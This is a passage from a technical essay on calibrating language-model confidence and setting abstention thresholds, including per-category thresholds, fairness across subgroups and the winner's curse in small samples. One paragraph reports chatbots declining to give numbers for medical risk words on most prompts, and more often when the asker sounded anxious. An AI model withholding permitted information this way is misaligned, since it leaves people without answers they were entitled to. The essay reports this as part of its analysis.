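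The calibration results for that specialty are also doubtful. For GPT-4.1, Testoni and Calixto report an average of 0.016 across the ECE and the Brier score. At 31% accuracy, confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance should give a Brier score of at least 0.21, so the average should be above 0.10.

Testoni and Calixto also sorted the questions by what they asked for, such as a diagnosis, a treatment or a definition. Definitions were the easiest, and questions about procedures and operations were the hardest. Only one of the ten open models, OpenBioLLM-70B, got more than 70% of the procedure and operation questions right, and it had the worst calibration and discrimination on them. Confidence also tended to separate right answers from wrong ones less well on the harder types. A cardiology category contains both definitions and procedures, so it mixes easy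 questions with hard ones.

### Underconfident on films, overconfident on toys

Calibration can change direction from one category to another. For *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), Ravikumar tested four models in May 2026: Mistral Large, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model recommended ten items to each of about 300 users per catalogue, based on the users' earlier choices. The catalogues were MovieLens (films), Amazon Toys and Yelp (local businesses). A recommendation counted as right if the item was in the catalogue.

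On MovieLens, 97% to 99% of the recommended titles existed, but the models' average confidence was 78% to 86%, so all four were underconfident. On Amazon Toys, only 39% to 51% existed, and all four models were overconfident by 24 to 43 percentage points. On Yelp, three were underconfident and one was overconfident. Each model's confidence was nearly the same across the three catalogues, so whether it was too low or too high depended mostly on the catalogue.

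*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) also found that models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

Recalibrating each catalogue separately could correct the average confidence, but it would not make thresholds useful here. Ravikumar tested thresholds on stated confidence at four levels of strictness for every model and catalogue. The share of invented items fell by at most 1.65 percentage points, and it rose in 18 of 48 cases.

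The prompt may be partly responsible. Ravikumar suggests that the models rated how good a recommendation was, not whether the item existed. A prompt that mentioned the catalogue cut Llama's invented items on Yelp from 12.9% to 1.5%, but it also changed which items the model recommended, so better confidence alone does not explain the drop.

The error rates depend on how one decides whether an item exists. On a hand-checked sample from Amazon Toys, a common text-matching rule found 94% of the items in the catalogue, while a person found 49%. Ravikumar used a language model as the judge, after comparing it with 201 human decisions. It was wrong on about 22% of the Amazon items, but it wrongly accepted items almost as often as it wrongly rejected them, so the errors nearly cancelled out. The remaining error is far too small to explain the gap between films and toys.

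### Why small categories look badly calibrated

Smaller differences in calibration are harder to trust, because the expected calibration error tends to come out too high in small samples. Consider a bin of answers with 80% confidence from a perfectly calibrated model. In the long run, 80% of them are right. In a sample of 10 answers, the share might be 70% or 90%, and on average it will be about 10 percentage points away from 80%. With 1,000 answers, the average distance is about 1 point. For a perfectly calibrated bin with confidence p and $n_b$ answers, the expected gap is roughly

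$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n_b}}.$$

The ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so chance gaps above and below 80% add up instead of cancelling. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, a category with 100 questions in ten such bins would have an ECE of about 0.10, and one with 10,000 questions would have an ECE of about 0.01. Ranking categories by ECE can therefore put the smallest ones last because they are small. In *Mind the Gap*, the five less common specialties have between 106 and 372 questions, so their ECEs are not directly comparable.

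*Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) shows on real data that the number of test images can affect calibration measures. It compares a test set of images of light-skinned patients with a random sample from that set, containing only as many images as there were of dark-skinned patients. Most of the calibration measures differed significantly between the two, although the model was the same. An auditor who compared the full light-skinned set with the smaller dark-skinned one could have mistaken this effect for unequal treatment.

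*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) showed with simulated data that the bias is largest when the model is well calibrated. When calibration is poor, random variation matters more. In *The Confidence Trap* (2026), random samples from one set of 771 sentences had an average ECE of 0.263 with 50 sentences and 0.240 with 500, a modest bias. But the standard deviation with 50 sentences was 0.038, so two samples of that size could easily differ by 0.05 by chance.

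Several corrections exist. The simplest is to cut every category to the size of the smallest before comparing them, which wastes data. Another is to subtract the error that chance alone would produce. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, analyse an estimator of this kind, which weather forecasters had developed earlier. It uses squared gaps:

$$\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\left[(\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b)^2-\frac{\text{acc}_b(1-\text{acc}_b)}{n_b-1}\right].$$

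If 7 of 10 answers with 80% confidence are right, the squared gap is 0.010 and the correction is 0.023, so that bin contributes a negative amount. Over many bins or samples, the negative and positive amounts cancel for a well-calibrated model. The total for a single small category can still be slightly below zero, which means the data show no calibration error.

The choice of bins also affects the measured error. Roelofs and colleagues recommend putting the same number of answers in each bin instead of using bins of equal width. Their method, ECE-sweep, adds bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. It had less bias than the subtraction method for poorly calibrated models but did worse for well-calibrated ones. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) combines an adaptive number of bins with the subtraction and reports less bias than either gives alone.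 Too few bins instead make the measured error too low, because overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin cancel out. Kumar and colleagues found that the usual 15 bins showed less than half of an image classifier's true calibration error.

The corrections remove the upward bias but not the random variation, so an estimate for a small category still needs a confidence interval. The AUROC does not have this bias, because its expected value is the same in small and large samples, but it varies just as much when there are few errors.

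### When abstention depends on the wording

Many models abstain without any threshold, and how often they do so varies with the question. In March 2025, *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) asked four chatbots to give numbers for words such as "rare" and "common" when they describe a medical risk. Each chatbot received 800 prompts, and a reply without a number counted as an abstention. ChatGPT-4o abstained on 93.5% of the prompts, Gemini 2.0 on 93.0%, Grok 2.0 on 76.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30.9%. Newer versions have since replaced all four chatbots.

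The chatbots abstained more when the condition was severe (odds ratio 3.25) and when the person sounded anxious (odds ratio 4.63). For a chatbot that abstains half the time, an odds ratio of 4.63 would raise the rate to 82%. Claude abstained on 43% of the anxious prompts and, by implication, on about 19% of the others. Anxious wording does not make the meaning of "rare" harder to know, so the extra abstentions look like caution about the situation rather than doubt about the answer. An operator who compared abstention rates between subjects such as oncology and dermatology could mistake that caution for a lack of knowledge.

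A model that abstains less in a subject does not necessarily know it better. *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* (Avnat, Levy and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both now old models, on about 24,500 short medical questions with "I do not know" as an option. On the 22,000 questions that asked for a number, such as how often a disease causes a symptom, GPT-4 answered 96% and got 57% of those right, while Claude answered 64% and got 61% of those right.

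Across medical disciplines, the share of questions a model answered did not correlate significantly with its accuracy on those questions (0.12 for Claude and 0.43 for GPT-4). The reported p-values imply that only about 14 disciplines were compared, too few to rule out a fairly strong link for GPT-4. The correlation could also be weak even if the models abstained on the right questions. A model that withheld exactly its doubtful answers could be equally accurate in every discipline while answering most of the questions in one and few in another. To find out whether abstention works in a category, the operator has to make the model guess after it abstains, as Zong and colleagues did.

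## One threshold for all questions or one for each category

Whether each category should have its own threshold depends on the operator's aim, even when confidence scores distinguish right from wrong answers better in some categories than in others. A single threshold is enough to keep the total penalty for errors and abstentions low, provided that a given confidence score corresponds to the same probability of being correct in every category. Other aims, such as limiting the error rate in each category, require different thresholds and usually reduce the number of questions answered.

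### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs E, an abstention costs A and a right answer costs nothing. An answer with probability p of being right costs (1 − p)E on average if the system releases it, and A if the system withholds it. Releasing it is at least as cheap when

$$(1-p)E \le A, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p \ge 1-\frac{A}{E}.$$

Chow's rule sets the threshold by comparing the harm of a wrong answer with the harm of an abstention. If a wrong answer does as much harm as 20 abstentions, the threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. The 0.7 threshold implied by the I-CALM payoffs follows from the same rule. The formula does not include the category of question, so one threshold is best for all categories if confidence is calibrated within each one and wrong answers and abstentions do the same harm in all of them.

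Operators who cannot say how bad an abstention is compared with a wrong answer may instead limit the error rate and answer as many questions as possible, or set a minimum coverage and make the error rate as low as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both aims lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's. The system releases answers whose probability of being wrong is below a cut-off. If many answers lie exactly at the cut-off, it may have to release a random share of them. The cut-off is usually higher than the error limit, because the limit applies to the average across all released answers. Under a limit of 5%, the riskiest answers released may have a 10% or 12% chance of being wrong, since safer ones bring the average down.

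### Separate thresholds as a form of recalibration

Chow's rule uses the true probability of being right, but a real system has only a raw confidence score, s. Let $q_c(s)$ be the share of right answers among those in category c with score s. If this share rises with the score, then

$$q_c(s) \ge 1-\frac{A}{E} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s \ge t_c, \qquad\text{where } q_c(t_c) = 1-\frac{A}{E}.$$

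Suppose wrong answers are harmful enough that the system should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. In cardiology, answers reach that likelihood at a raw score of 0.75, but in dermatology only at 0.97. The operator can set thresholds of 0.75 and 0.97 on the raw scores, or convert the scores into probabilities for each specialty and apply a single threshold of 0.90. The system releases the same answers either way.

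To set a threshold, the operator has to measure only one point on each category's curve. Recalibration requires measuring the whole curve, but the operator can then change the penalties for wrong answers and abstentions without measuring again. Neither method helps in a category where the curve is flat, because a higher score there doesn't mean the answer is more likely to be correct.

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) describe both single and separate thresholds in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. They give several reasons for using separate thresholds: for some inputs, the confidence score may be less reliable, mistakes may be more serious, or the model may be more accurate. Greater accuracy alone is not a sufficient reason, because with calibrated confidence a single threshold already lets the system answer more of the easy questions.

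Some evidence from real documents fits this equivalence. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 13,859 items of information from the text of 800 receipts and got 49% right. Gurram sorted the items into three groups by how well software could locate each one in the receipt. With a simple confidence score, separate thresholds for the groups let the system accept more items than a single threshold could under the same error limit. A more flexible score, trained with the same location information as an input, made separate thresholds unnecessary and potentially harmful. The advantage of separate thresholds also disappeared when other models read the same receipts, and a single threshold did better on two sets of documents that Claude read more accurately. An operator who can retrain the score may therefore get better results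 by including the category as an input than by adding separate thresholds afterwards.

### Unequal costs and separate limits

Even when confidence is perfectly calibrated, categories should have different thresholds if the harm from a wrong answer, relative to the harm from abstaining, differs between them. If these harms are $E_c$ and $A_c$ for category c, the threshold is $1 - A_c/E_c$. The threshold is 0.98 for drug doses if a wrong answer is as bad as 50 abstentions, and 0.80 for visiting hours if a wrong answer is only as bad as five. Withholding an answer about a dose may do more harm at night, when no pharmacist is available, which would lower the threshold.

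The penalties for mistakes and abstentions can also depend on the right answer. *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* (Casacuberta and Kanade, 2025) gives an example with yes-or-no questions. A mistake carries a penalty of 1, while an abstention carries a penalty of 0.3 if the truth is yes and 0.1 if it is no. The policy with the lowest expected penalty is to answer "yes" with at least 75% confidence, answer "no" with at least 87.5% confidence, and otherwise abstain.

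Thresholds can also differ because each category has its own error limit. A hospital might promise that at most 5% of the answers it releases in any specialty will be wrong, so that no patient's safety depends on the system's accuracy in other specialties. A single threshold can't generally guarantee that limit in every specialty. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which a single threshold broke the error limit for individual groups in 47% of resampled trials after a moderate change in the mix of groups.

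### A worked example with two categories

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions in each of two categories, and its confidence is perfectly calibrated in both.

| Chance of being right | Questions in category A | Questions in category B |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 500 | 200 |
| 90% | 400 | 0 |
| 88% | 0 | 300 |
| 70% | 100 | 0 |
| 65% | 0 | 500 |

If the system answered everything, it would be wrong on 8% of the questions in A and 21.5% of those in B. The operator wants as many answers as possible with an overall error rate of at most 5%.

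The system starts with the 700 answers that have a 98% chance of being right, which contain 14 errors on average. Adding the 400 answers at 90% brings the total to 1,100 answers and 54 errors, an error rate of 4.9%. There is room for a few of the answers at 88%. If x is their number,

$$54 + 0.12x = 0.05\,(1100 + x), \quad\text{so}\quad x \approx 14.$$

The system releases 1,114 answers. It gets 50 of the 900 in category A wrong, an error rate of 5.6%, and fewer than six of the 214 in category B, an error rate of 2.7%. Category A exceeds the 5% limit even though it is easier, because nearly half of its released answers lie just above the cut-off, while nearly all of those in B lie far above it.

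If the operator applies the 5% limit to each category, the system can release the 500 answers at 98% and 300 of those at 90% in A, with 40 errors in 800 answers. In B, it can release the 200 answers at 98% and 85 of those at 88%, with 14 errors in 285 answers. Meeting the limit in both categories reduces the total by 29 answers, from 1,114 to 1,085.

The system now withholds 100 answers in A that have a 90% chance of being right and releases 85 in B that have only an 88% chance. Under Chow's rule, this treats an abstention as 10% as bad as an error in A and 12% as bad in B. An operator who believes the ratio is the same in both categories has reason to question these thresholds.

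Unlike Chow's rule, an error limit also has the weakness of depending on the mix of questions. If category A received another 1,000 questions at 98%, answering all 2,000 would produce 100 errors, exactly 5%. The system could then release the 100 answers at 70% that it withheld before. They would be no more likely to be correct, but the extra easy questions would have lowered the average error rate. An operator with a limit for each category can guard against this by adding a minimum confidence below which the system never answers.

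### Equal error rates, equal coverage and equal treatment

An operator might instead want the system to answer the same share of questions in every category, so that people asking about B get as much help as people asking about A. In the example, the system can then answer at most 50% of the questions in each category while keeping the overall error rate at 5%. The table compares the three policies.

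| Policy | Answers in A | Answers in B | Total | Error rate in A | Error rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, 5% limit overall | 900 | 214 | 1,114 | 5.6% | 2.7% |
| 5% limit in each category | 800 | 285 | 1,085 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Equal coverage, 5% limit overall | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 2.0% | 8.0% |

Only the single threshold treats borderline questions equally, because the system stops answering at the same chance of being right in both categories. This is also why it gives the most answers. Error rates and coverage depend on how the answers are spread above and below the cut-off, so they will usually differ between the categories if one has more hard questions. The operator has to move at least one cut-off to make the error rates equal, and generally has to move it to a different point to make coverage equal.

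Two categories can have both equal error rates and equal coverage only where their risk-coverage curves meet. In the example, the curves meet only at coverage of 20% or less, where the system releases only answers at 98%. The system would then release at most 400 answers, and it would have to withhold 300 answers in A that are as safe as those it releases in B.

Better calibration does not remove the conflict. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, prove that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of the group. But the average of a calibrated score equals the accuracy in each category. If accuracy differs between categories, the distribution of scores must differ too, and coverage will be unequal at some thresholds.

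Fairness researchers have names for these aims. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) discusses three standard criteria, called independence, separation and sufficiency, and notes that a single threshold that ignores group membership typically can't satisfy them. For abstention, independence means equal coverage in every group. Separation means that the share of right answers released is the same in every group, and so is the share of wrong answers released. Sufficiency means that released answers are equally accurate in every group, and so are withheld answers. The separate 5% limits in the example meet only the first half of sufficiency, because the withheld answers would have been right 80% of the time in A and 72% in B.

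The choice between limiting errors in each category and equalizing coverage depends on who would be harmed. Limiting errors protects people who act on the answers, while equal coverage helps people who would otherwise get no answer. An operator should report both the error rate and the coverage for each category. With a single threshold, category B has the lower error rate, so error rates alone would make it look better served, even though the system leaves 79% of the questions in that category unanswered.

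### Thresholds for each possible answer

Using several thresholds is an older idea than language models. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, studied programs that sort inputs into classes, such as types of crop. They set a threshold for each class that the program could give as its answer. The categories in this example are types of question rather than possible answers, but the reasoning is much the same.

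Chow's rule is optimal when the probabilities are exact. Fumera and colleagues considered a program that overestimates the probability of one class and underestimates that of another when the two are hard to tell apart. With a single threshold, the program gives too many answers of the first class and too few of the second. No single value can correct both mistakes, but a higher threshold for the first class and a lower one for the second can. In their example, the two thresholds produce exactly the decisions that Chow's rule would make with the true probabilities.

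They state that, for any rejection rate, some set of class thresholds is at least as accurate as the best single threshold, because the operator can always set all the thresholds to the same value. Finding better values is difficult. Their algorithm starts with thresholds so low that the program rejects nothing. At each step it tries raising each threshold by various amounts and keeps the change that gains the most accuracy for each additional rejection. It stops when no change raises accuracy without exceeding the permitted rejection rate. This search can miss the best combination. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a later method, by Fischer and others, that finds the best set of local thresholds exactly in a practical amount of computing time.

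Fumera and colleagues tested their algorithm on 10,944 pixels from optical and radar images of farmland near Feltwell in England. Two programs sorted the pixels into five classes, such as sugar beet and bare soil. Using a separate threshold for each class gave higher accuracy than using a single threshold at every rejection rate up to 20%. However, the researchers chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 pixels that they used to measure accuracy. Five thresholds can fit the quirks of a test set better than one can, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain would remain on new images.

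*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2026) applies class thresholds to language models. Its method aims for a chosen accuracy, such as 95%, both among the answers with each predicted label and among the cases with each true label. It first limits the system to inputs that resemble training examples the model classified correctly, then tightens that limit until the calculated threshold for every class reaches 0.95. If no limit achieves this, the system answers nothing, a sign that the model or the data are too weak for the target. Schmaltz tested the method on judging the tone of film reviews and checking facts, and found it more robust to unfamiliar inputs than methods that rely on the model's usual output probabilities.

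### One score for groups that overlap

Recalibrating each category separately can give a question more than one probability if it belongs to several categories. A question about a child's heart murmur, for example, could receive one probability as a cardiology question and another as a paediatrics question. Multicalibration avoids this by producing a single score that is calibrated within every category on a list, even where the categories overlap.

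Let y be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, let p(x) be the score for question x, and let g(x) be 1 if the question belongs to group g and 0 otherwise. The score is multicalibrated with tolerance ε if, for every group on the list,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[g(x)\,(y-p(x)) \,\big|\, p(x)\bigr]\Bigr| \le \varepsilon.$$

Answers with 80% confidence must be right about 80% of the time in cardiology, in paediatrics and in every other listed group. The usual algorithm looks for a group and a confidence level at which the scores are wrong on average, adjusts those scores, and repeats until it finds no more errors of this kind. The guarantee covers only listed groups, so scores that are calibrated in cardiology and in paediatrics may still be miscalibrated in paediatric cardiology unless the operator lists that group too.

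With a multicalibrated score, the operator can return to Chow's rule with a single threshold, because the score already accounts for differences between groups. Casacuberta and Kanade prove that this works for a wide range of penalties for errors and abstentions. The system uses the penalties to calculate which predictions to release, and the operator can change the penalties without retraining the model. The total penalty is close to the lowest that any model in a chosen comparison class can achieve. In a test on 10,000 artificial cases, with an abstention penalized a fifth as much as an error, their method answered 53% of cases with an average penalty of 0.139. A decision tree trained for those particular penalties answered 4% with an average penalty of 0.194, but it had only three levels, so it was a weak baseline.

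The paper also studies abstention within each group. Its system has to be accurate overall, and in every group it may abstain only slightly more often than the best rule for that group, chosen from candidate rules that make no mistakes when they answer. Surprisingly, the system's score only needs to be calibrated overall and correct on average in each combination of a group and a candidate rule, rather than fully multicalibrated. The system then answers yes-or-no questions only when the predicted probability is very close to 0 or 1.

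This guarantee is weak for small groups because the tolerance applies to the whole population. If the tolerance is 1% and a group makes up 5% of the cases, the system could be wrong on up to 0.01/0.05 = 20% of that group's cases without breaking the guarantee. A group with 1% of the cases would have no useful protection. The method also needs enough labelled data and a learning algorithm that can find errors in every combination of group and rule.

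### How abstention can widen gaps between subgroups

Abstention can make a system more accurate on average but less accurate for some of its users. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using image and text classifiers that are now old and five datasets in which a misleading clue often accompanies the right label. For example, doctors commonly treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model that reads X-rays can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It may then miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

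The researchers divided each dataset into subgroups by label and clue, such as patients with fluid but no tube or other device. They raised a single confidence threshold and measured accuracy in each subgroup. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the least accurate subgroup benefited much less. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised that subgroup's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst subgroup's from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the model identified hair colour, accuracy in the worst subgroup fell as the system abstained more, because the model was more likely to be wrong in that subgroup when it was more confident. Results for the worst subgroup were mixed on the other three datasets.

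Some of the gap existed before any abstention. To isolate the effect of the threshold, Jones and colleagues compared each system with an imaginary one that released the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chose them at random, without regard to subgroup. The real systems did substantially worse on the worst subgroup, because selecting answers by confidence score benefited the subgroups that already had accurate answers.

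### Why accuracy at full coverage matters

Jones and colleagues explain these results with a quantity called the margin. It equals the model's confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if the answer is wrong. Confidence here starts at zero, when a yes-or-no classifier is evenly split, and has no upper limit. At a threshold of τ, the system releases right answers with margins of τ or more and wrong answers with margins of −τ or less. If F(m) is the share of margins at or below m, the accuracy of the released answers is

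$$\frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau)+1-F(\tau)}.$$

Suppose the margins in three subgroups follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1 and different averages.

| Average margin | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84.1% | 95.6% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 68.2% |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 31.8% |

In the last row, most of the curve is on the wrong-answer side. Raising the threshold removes the uncertain answers in the middle and leaves the two tails, and the tail of confident mistakes is larger. If this subgroup makes up a tenth of the population and the subgroup in the top row makes up the rest, raising the threshold increases average accuracy from 80% to 91% but reduces accuracy in the smaller subgroup from 40% to 32%.

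Jones and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for a broad family of symmetric curves, including normal ones. A higher threshold never lowers accuracy if accuracy at full coverage is at least 50%, and never raises it if accuracy at full coverage is below 50%. Gaps can also widen even when every subgroup improves. In the table, the difference between the top two rows grows from 24 to 27 percentage points.

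To do at least as well as random selection on the worst subgroup, the system has to abstain on that subgroup much more often when it first begins to raise the threshold. Let $f_w(0)$ and $f_o(0)$ be the densities of answers with a margin near zero in the worst subgroup and in all the others. When accuracy is above 50% in both, a necessary condition is

$$\frac{f_w(0)}{f_o(0)} \ge \frac{\text{error rate in the worst subgroup}}{\text{error rate in the others}}.$$

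The error rates in the top two rows of the table are 40.1% and 15.9%, so the less accurate subgroup needs a density of barely confident answers at least 2.5 times that of the more accurate one. Its density is only 1.6 times as high. This condition is harder to meet when the gap in accuracy at full coverage is larger.

The 50% rule does not apply to every system because it depends on the shape of the curve. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, and on the chest X-rays, the worst subgroup had more than 50% accuracy at full coverage, but its curve was lopsided, and its accuracy rose and then fell as the threshold increased. Language models can break the rule in the other direction. In Cacioli's trivia test, the base version of Llama-3-8B got fewer than half of the questions right, yet its error rate halved when it answered only the half it was most confident about. The deciding factor is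 whether confidence separates right from wrong answers within the subgroup.

Setting separate thresholds does not always help. For the worst subgroup in the celebrity photographs, raising the threshold makes the released answers less accurate, so a strict threshold will not help. The operator needs a better model or a better confidence score, or has to send all of that subgroup's photographs to a person.

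### Later remedies and replies

Jones and colleagues proposed improving the model before adding a threshold. They trained it with group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the error measure for the worst-performing subgroup. This made accuracy much more similar across subgroups when the model answered every case. Abstention then improved accuracy in all subgroups, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays. The method needs subgroup labels for the training data, which developers often do not have.

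Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) change the decision rule instead. In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, they derive the most accurate classifier that satisfies given limits on abstention and on unequal treatment of groups. Their procedure can adjust any classifier that produces scores, using only unlabelled data. In their experiments, a moderate amount of abstention let the classifier meet the fairness limits without the usual loss of accuracy. People still have to handle the cases on which it abstains.

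*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) deals with predicting quantities and sets a more modest goal, that the error in every subgroup should fall as the system abstains more. It proves that this holds if the model's features contain everything that group membership could reveal about the outcome. The system then predicts the average outcome for those features and abstains where outcomes vary most. This requirement on the features is close to the condition for a single threshold under Chow's rule, where a given confidence has to mean the same thing in every group.

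Sahoo and colleagues returned to the problem in November 2026 with three newer models that match images to descriptions. They compared two confidence scores: how far the best match scored above the runner-up (its lead), and the strength of the best match alone. With a threshold set for 80% coverage on Waterbirds, using the lead left coverage in the least-answered subgroup 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall figure. Using the strength of the best match reduced that gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error rate by 1.5 to 2.3 points. The lead varied with the background, and was larger for a waterbird photographed on water than for the same kind of bird on land.

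On NICO++, a set of everyday objects in six kinds of surroundings, the same change of score raised the worst group's error rate by 5.4 to 6.6 points and, with one of the models, did little for coverage. Sahoo and colleagues also compared each score with a deliberately crude baseline, made by mixing random noise into the lead. Noise makes coverage more equal because it makes abstention more arbitrary. For one model on NICO++, adding noise gave coverage at least as equal as the alternative score did, with no more errors. Any method meant to make abstention fairer should do better than added noise.

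Their results also qualify the earlier finding. On Waterbirds, the lead usually did worse than random selection on the least accurate subgroup, as in 2020. On NICO++, neither score was clearly worse than random selection. Abstention does not always widen gaps, and the risk seems greatest when the model relies on a misleading clue.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, so a single threshold withholds more answers for them. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises earlier methods for checking only a few broad groups. Its own method keeps decisions about a small subgroup consistent with the evidence from the larger groups that contain it, instead of abstaining because the subgroup has little data. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that an institution could use uncertainty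 as an excuse to abstain on people it would prefer not to serve.

### Distinctions that the score has lost

A threshold cannot make up for information missing from the confidence score. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that, like Model A in the first section, assigns 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time. All of its mistakes come from confusing minutes with hours, so anyone who looks at the questions could predict them. No threshold can separate these mistakes from the correct answers, because they all have the same score.

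The researchers make the argument precisely with the average squared error, which is the Brier score when answers are simply right or wrong. Let P be the original score, τ(P) the recalibrated score (τ is now a function, not a threshold) and q(P) the true share of right answers at each score. Then

$$\text{average squared error} = N + I + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\tau(P)-q(P))^2\bigr].$$

N is the uncertainty that would remain even with all the available information about a question and its answer. I is the variation in accuracy hidden when the score gives the same value to answers that differ in reliability. Recalibration can reduce only the last term. If the model in the example had stated 90% confidence, correcting it to 80% would reduce the average squared error from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 is all hidden variation.

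A single threshold cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score. Separate thresholds also use the question's category, so they can separate these answers if the categories capture the difference. For example, if a system gets every conversion between minutes and hours wrong, the operator can make those conversions a category and have the system withhold all of its answers there. Within a category, a threshold still cannot separate right and wrong answers that have the same score.

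To find such categories, Dey and colleagues propose a statistical test that checks whether a recalibrated score is still too high or too low for questions with particular features. In the example, the score is correct on average but 80 percentage points too high for time conversions. The test can find only patterns in the features the analyst chooses to examine. In their experiments, predictors that used more information than the original score could estimate confidence better, but some of that gain disappeared when the researchers converted the result back into an adjustment of the original score. A lower squared error did not always lead to better decisions about which answers to review.

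With a single score, it can also be unclear why confidence is low, and therefore where to send the question next. *Why LLMs Need Reject Options*, a researcher's note, argues that a confidence threshold can stop the system from answering directly, but that deciding whether to search for documents requires a separate estimate of whether the search would help.

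## Why a category that looks reliable in a small sample may not be

Suppose an operator tests a model on 20 categories of question, with 30 questions in each, and automates any category in which the model gets at least 29 right. The operator does not know that the model's true accuracy is 85% in all 20. The chance that a given category passes is

$$0.85^{30} + 30 \times 0.15 \times 0.85^{29} \approx 4.8\%,$$

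and the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is

$$1-(1-0.048)^{20} \approx 63\%.$$

After automating a category that passed, the operator expects about 3% of its answers to be wrong, but 15% are. The operator chose the category for its high score and then used the same score to estimate its accuracy. That tends to overestimate accuracy even when, as here, the questions are fair and the grading is correct. This selection effect is usually called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated the item's value the most.

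### How much the best score overstates accuracy

For one category with true accuracy p and n test questions, the measured accuracy typically misses the truth by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or 6.5 percentage points in the example. This is ordinary sampling error. It can go in either direction, and it averages zero for a category that the operator named before the test. The best of many scores is too high on average. If K categories all have accuracy p, the best score overstates it by roughly

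$$c_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $c_K$ is the average value of the largest of K random draws from a standard normal curve. It is 1.16 for 5 categories, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100, and for large K it grows roughly like $\sqrt{2\ln K}$. The formula gives 12 points for the example. The exact figure is 11, because no score can exceed 100%, so the best of the 20 categories scores about 96% on average. Going from 20 categories to 100 increases the overstatement by only a third, while going from 30 questions per category to 120 halves it.

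Real categories differ in accuracy, which reduces the role of chance in the ranking, because a category that is much more accurate than the others will usually rank first. They also differ in size. At 85% accuracy, a category with 10 questions has a 20% chance of a perfect score, while one with 100 questions has almost no chance. The smallest categories therefore tend to appear at both the top and the bottom of a ranking.

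In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect among language models on public leaderboards. They repeatedly split each of 14 benchmarks in half at random, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. The gap between the winner's two scores averaged 2.38 percentage points. For the full benchmarks, they estimate that the leading score is too high by amounts ranging from 0.09 points on a benchmark with 988 tasks to 3.86 points on one with 50.

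The best score among categories can overstate accuracy by more than the best score on a model leaderboard. Each category has its own questions, so the sampling errors in the scores are independent, and a category can rank first because its questions happened to be easy. Models on a leaderboard all answer the same questions, so an easy set raises every score together and has less effect on the ranking.

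### Repeated looks and redrawn categories

The more chances a category has to pass, the more likely it is to pass by luck. Suppose the operator in the example also checks the results after 20 questions and automates any category with no errors so far. The chance that a given category passes at either check is 6.6%, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does rises from 63% to 74%. If the operator instead repeated the original test every month with new questions and automated whatever passed, each category would have a 45% chance of passing at least once in a year.

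Trying several prompts or confidence thresholds in each category has a similar effect. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tested 11 open models on mathematics and law questions, with a shortlist of prompts for each model. The best prompt's score on the questions used to choose it averaged 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above the researchers' reference. That range exaggerates the problem, because the reference gives weight to every prompt on the shortlist, including the poor ones. When the researchers instead chose the prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, averaging ten such splits, the scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the best prompt's. This gap is a better guide to how much reusing questions inflates scores. In simulations, the overstatement grew with the number of candidates.

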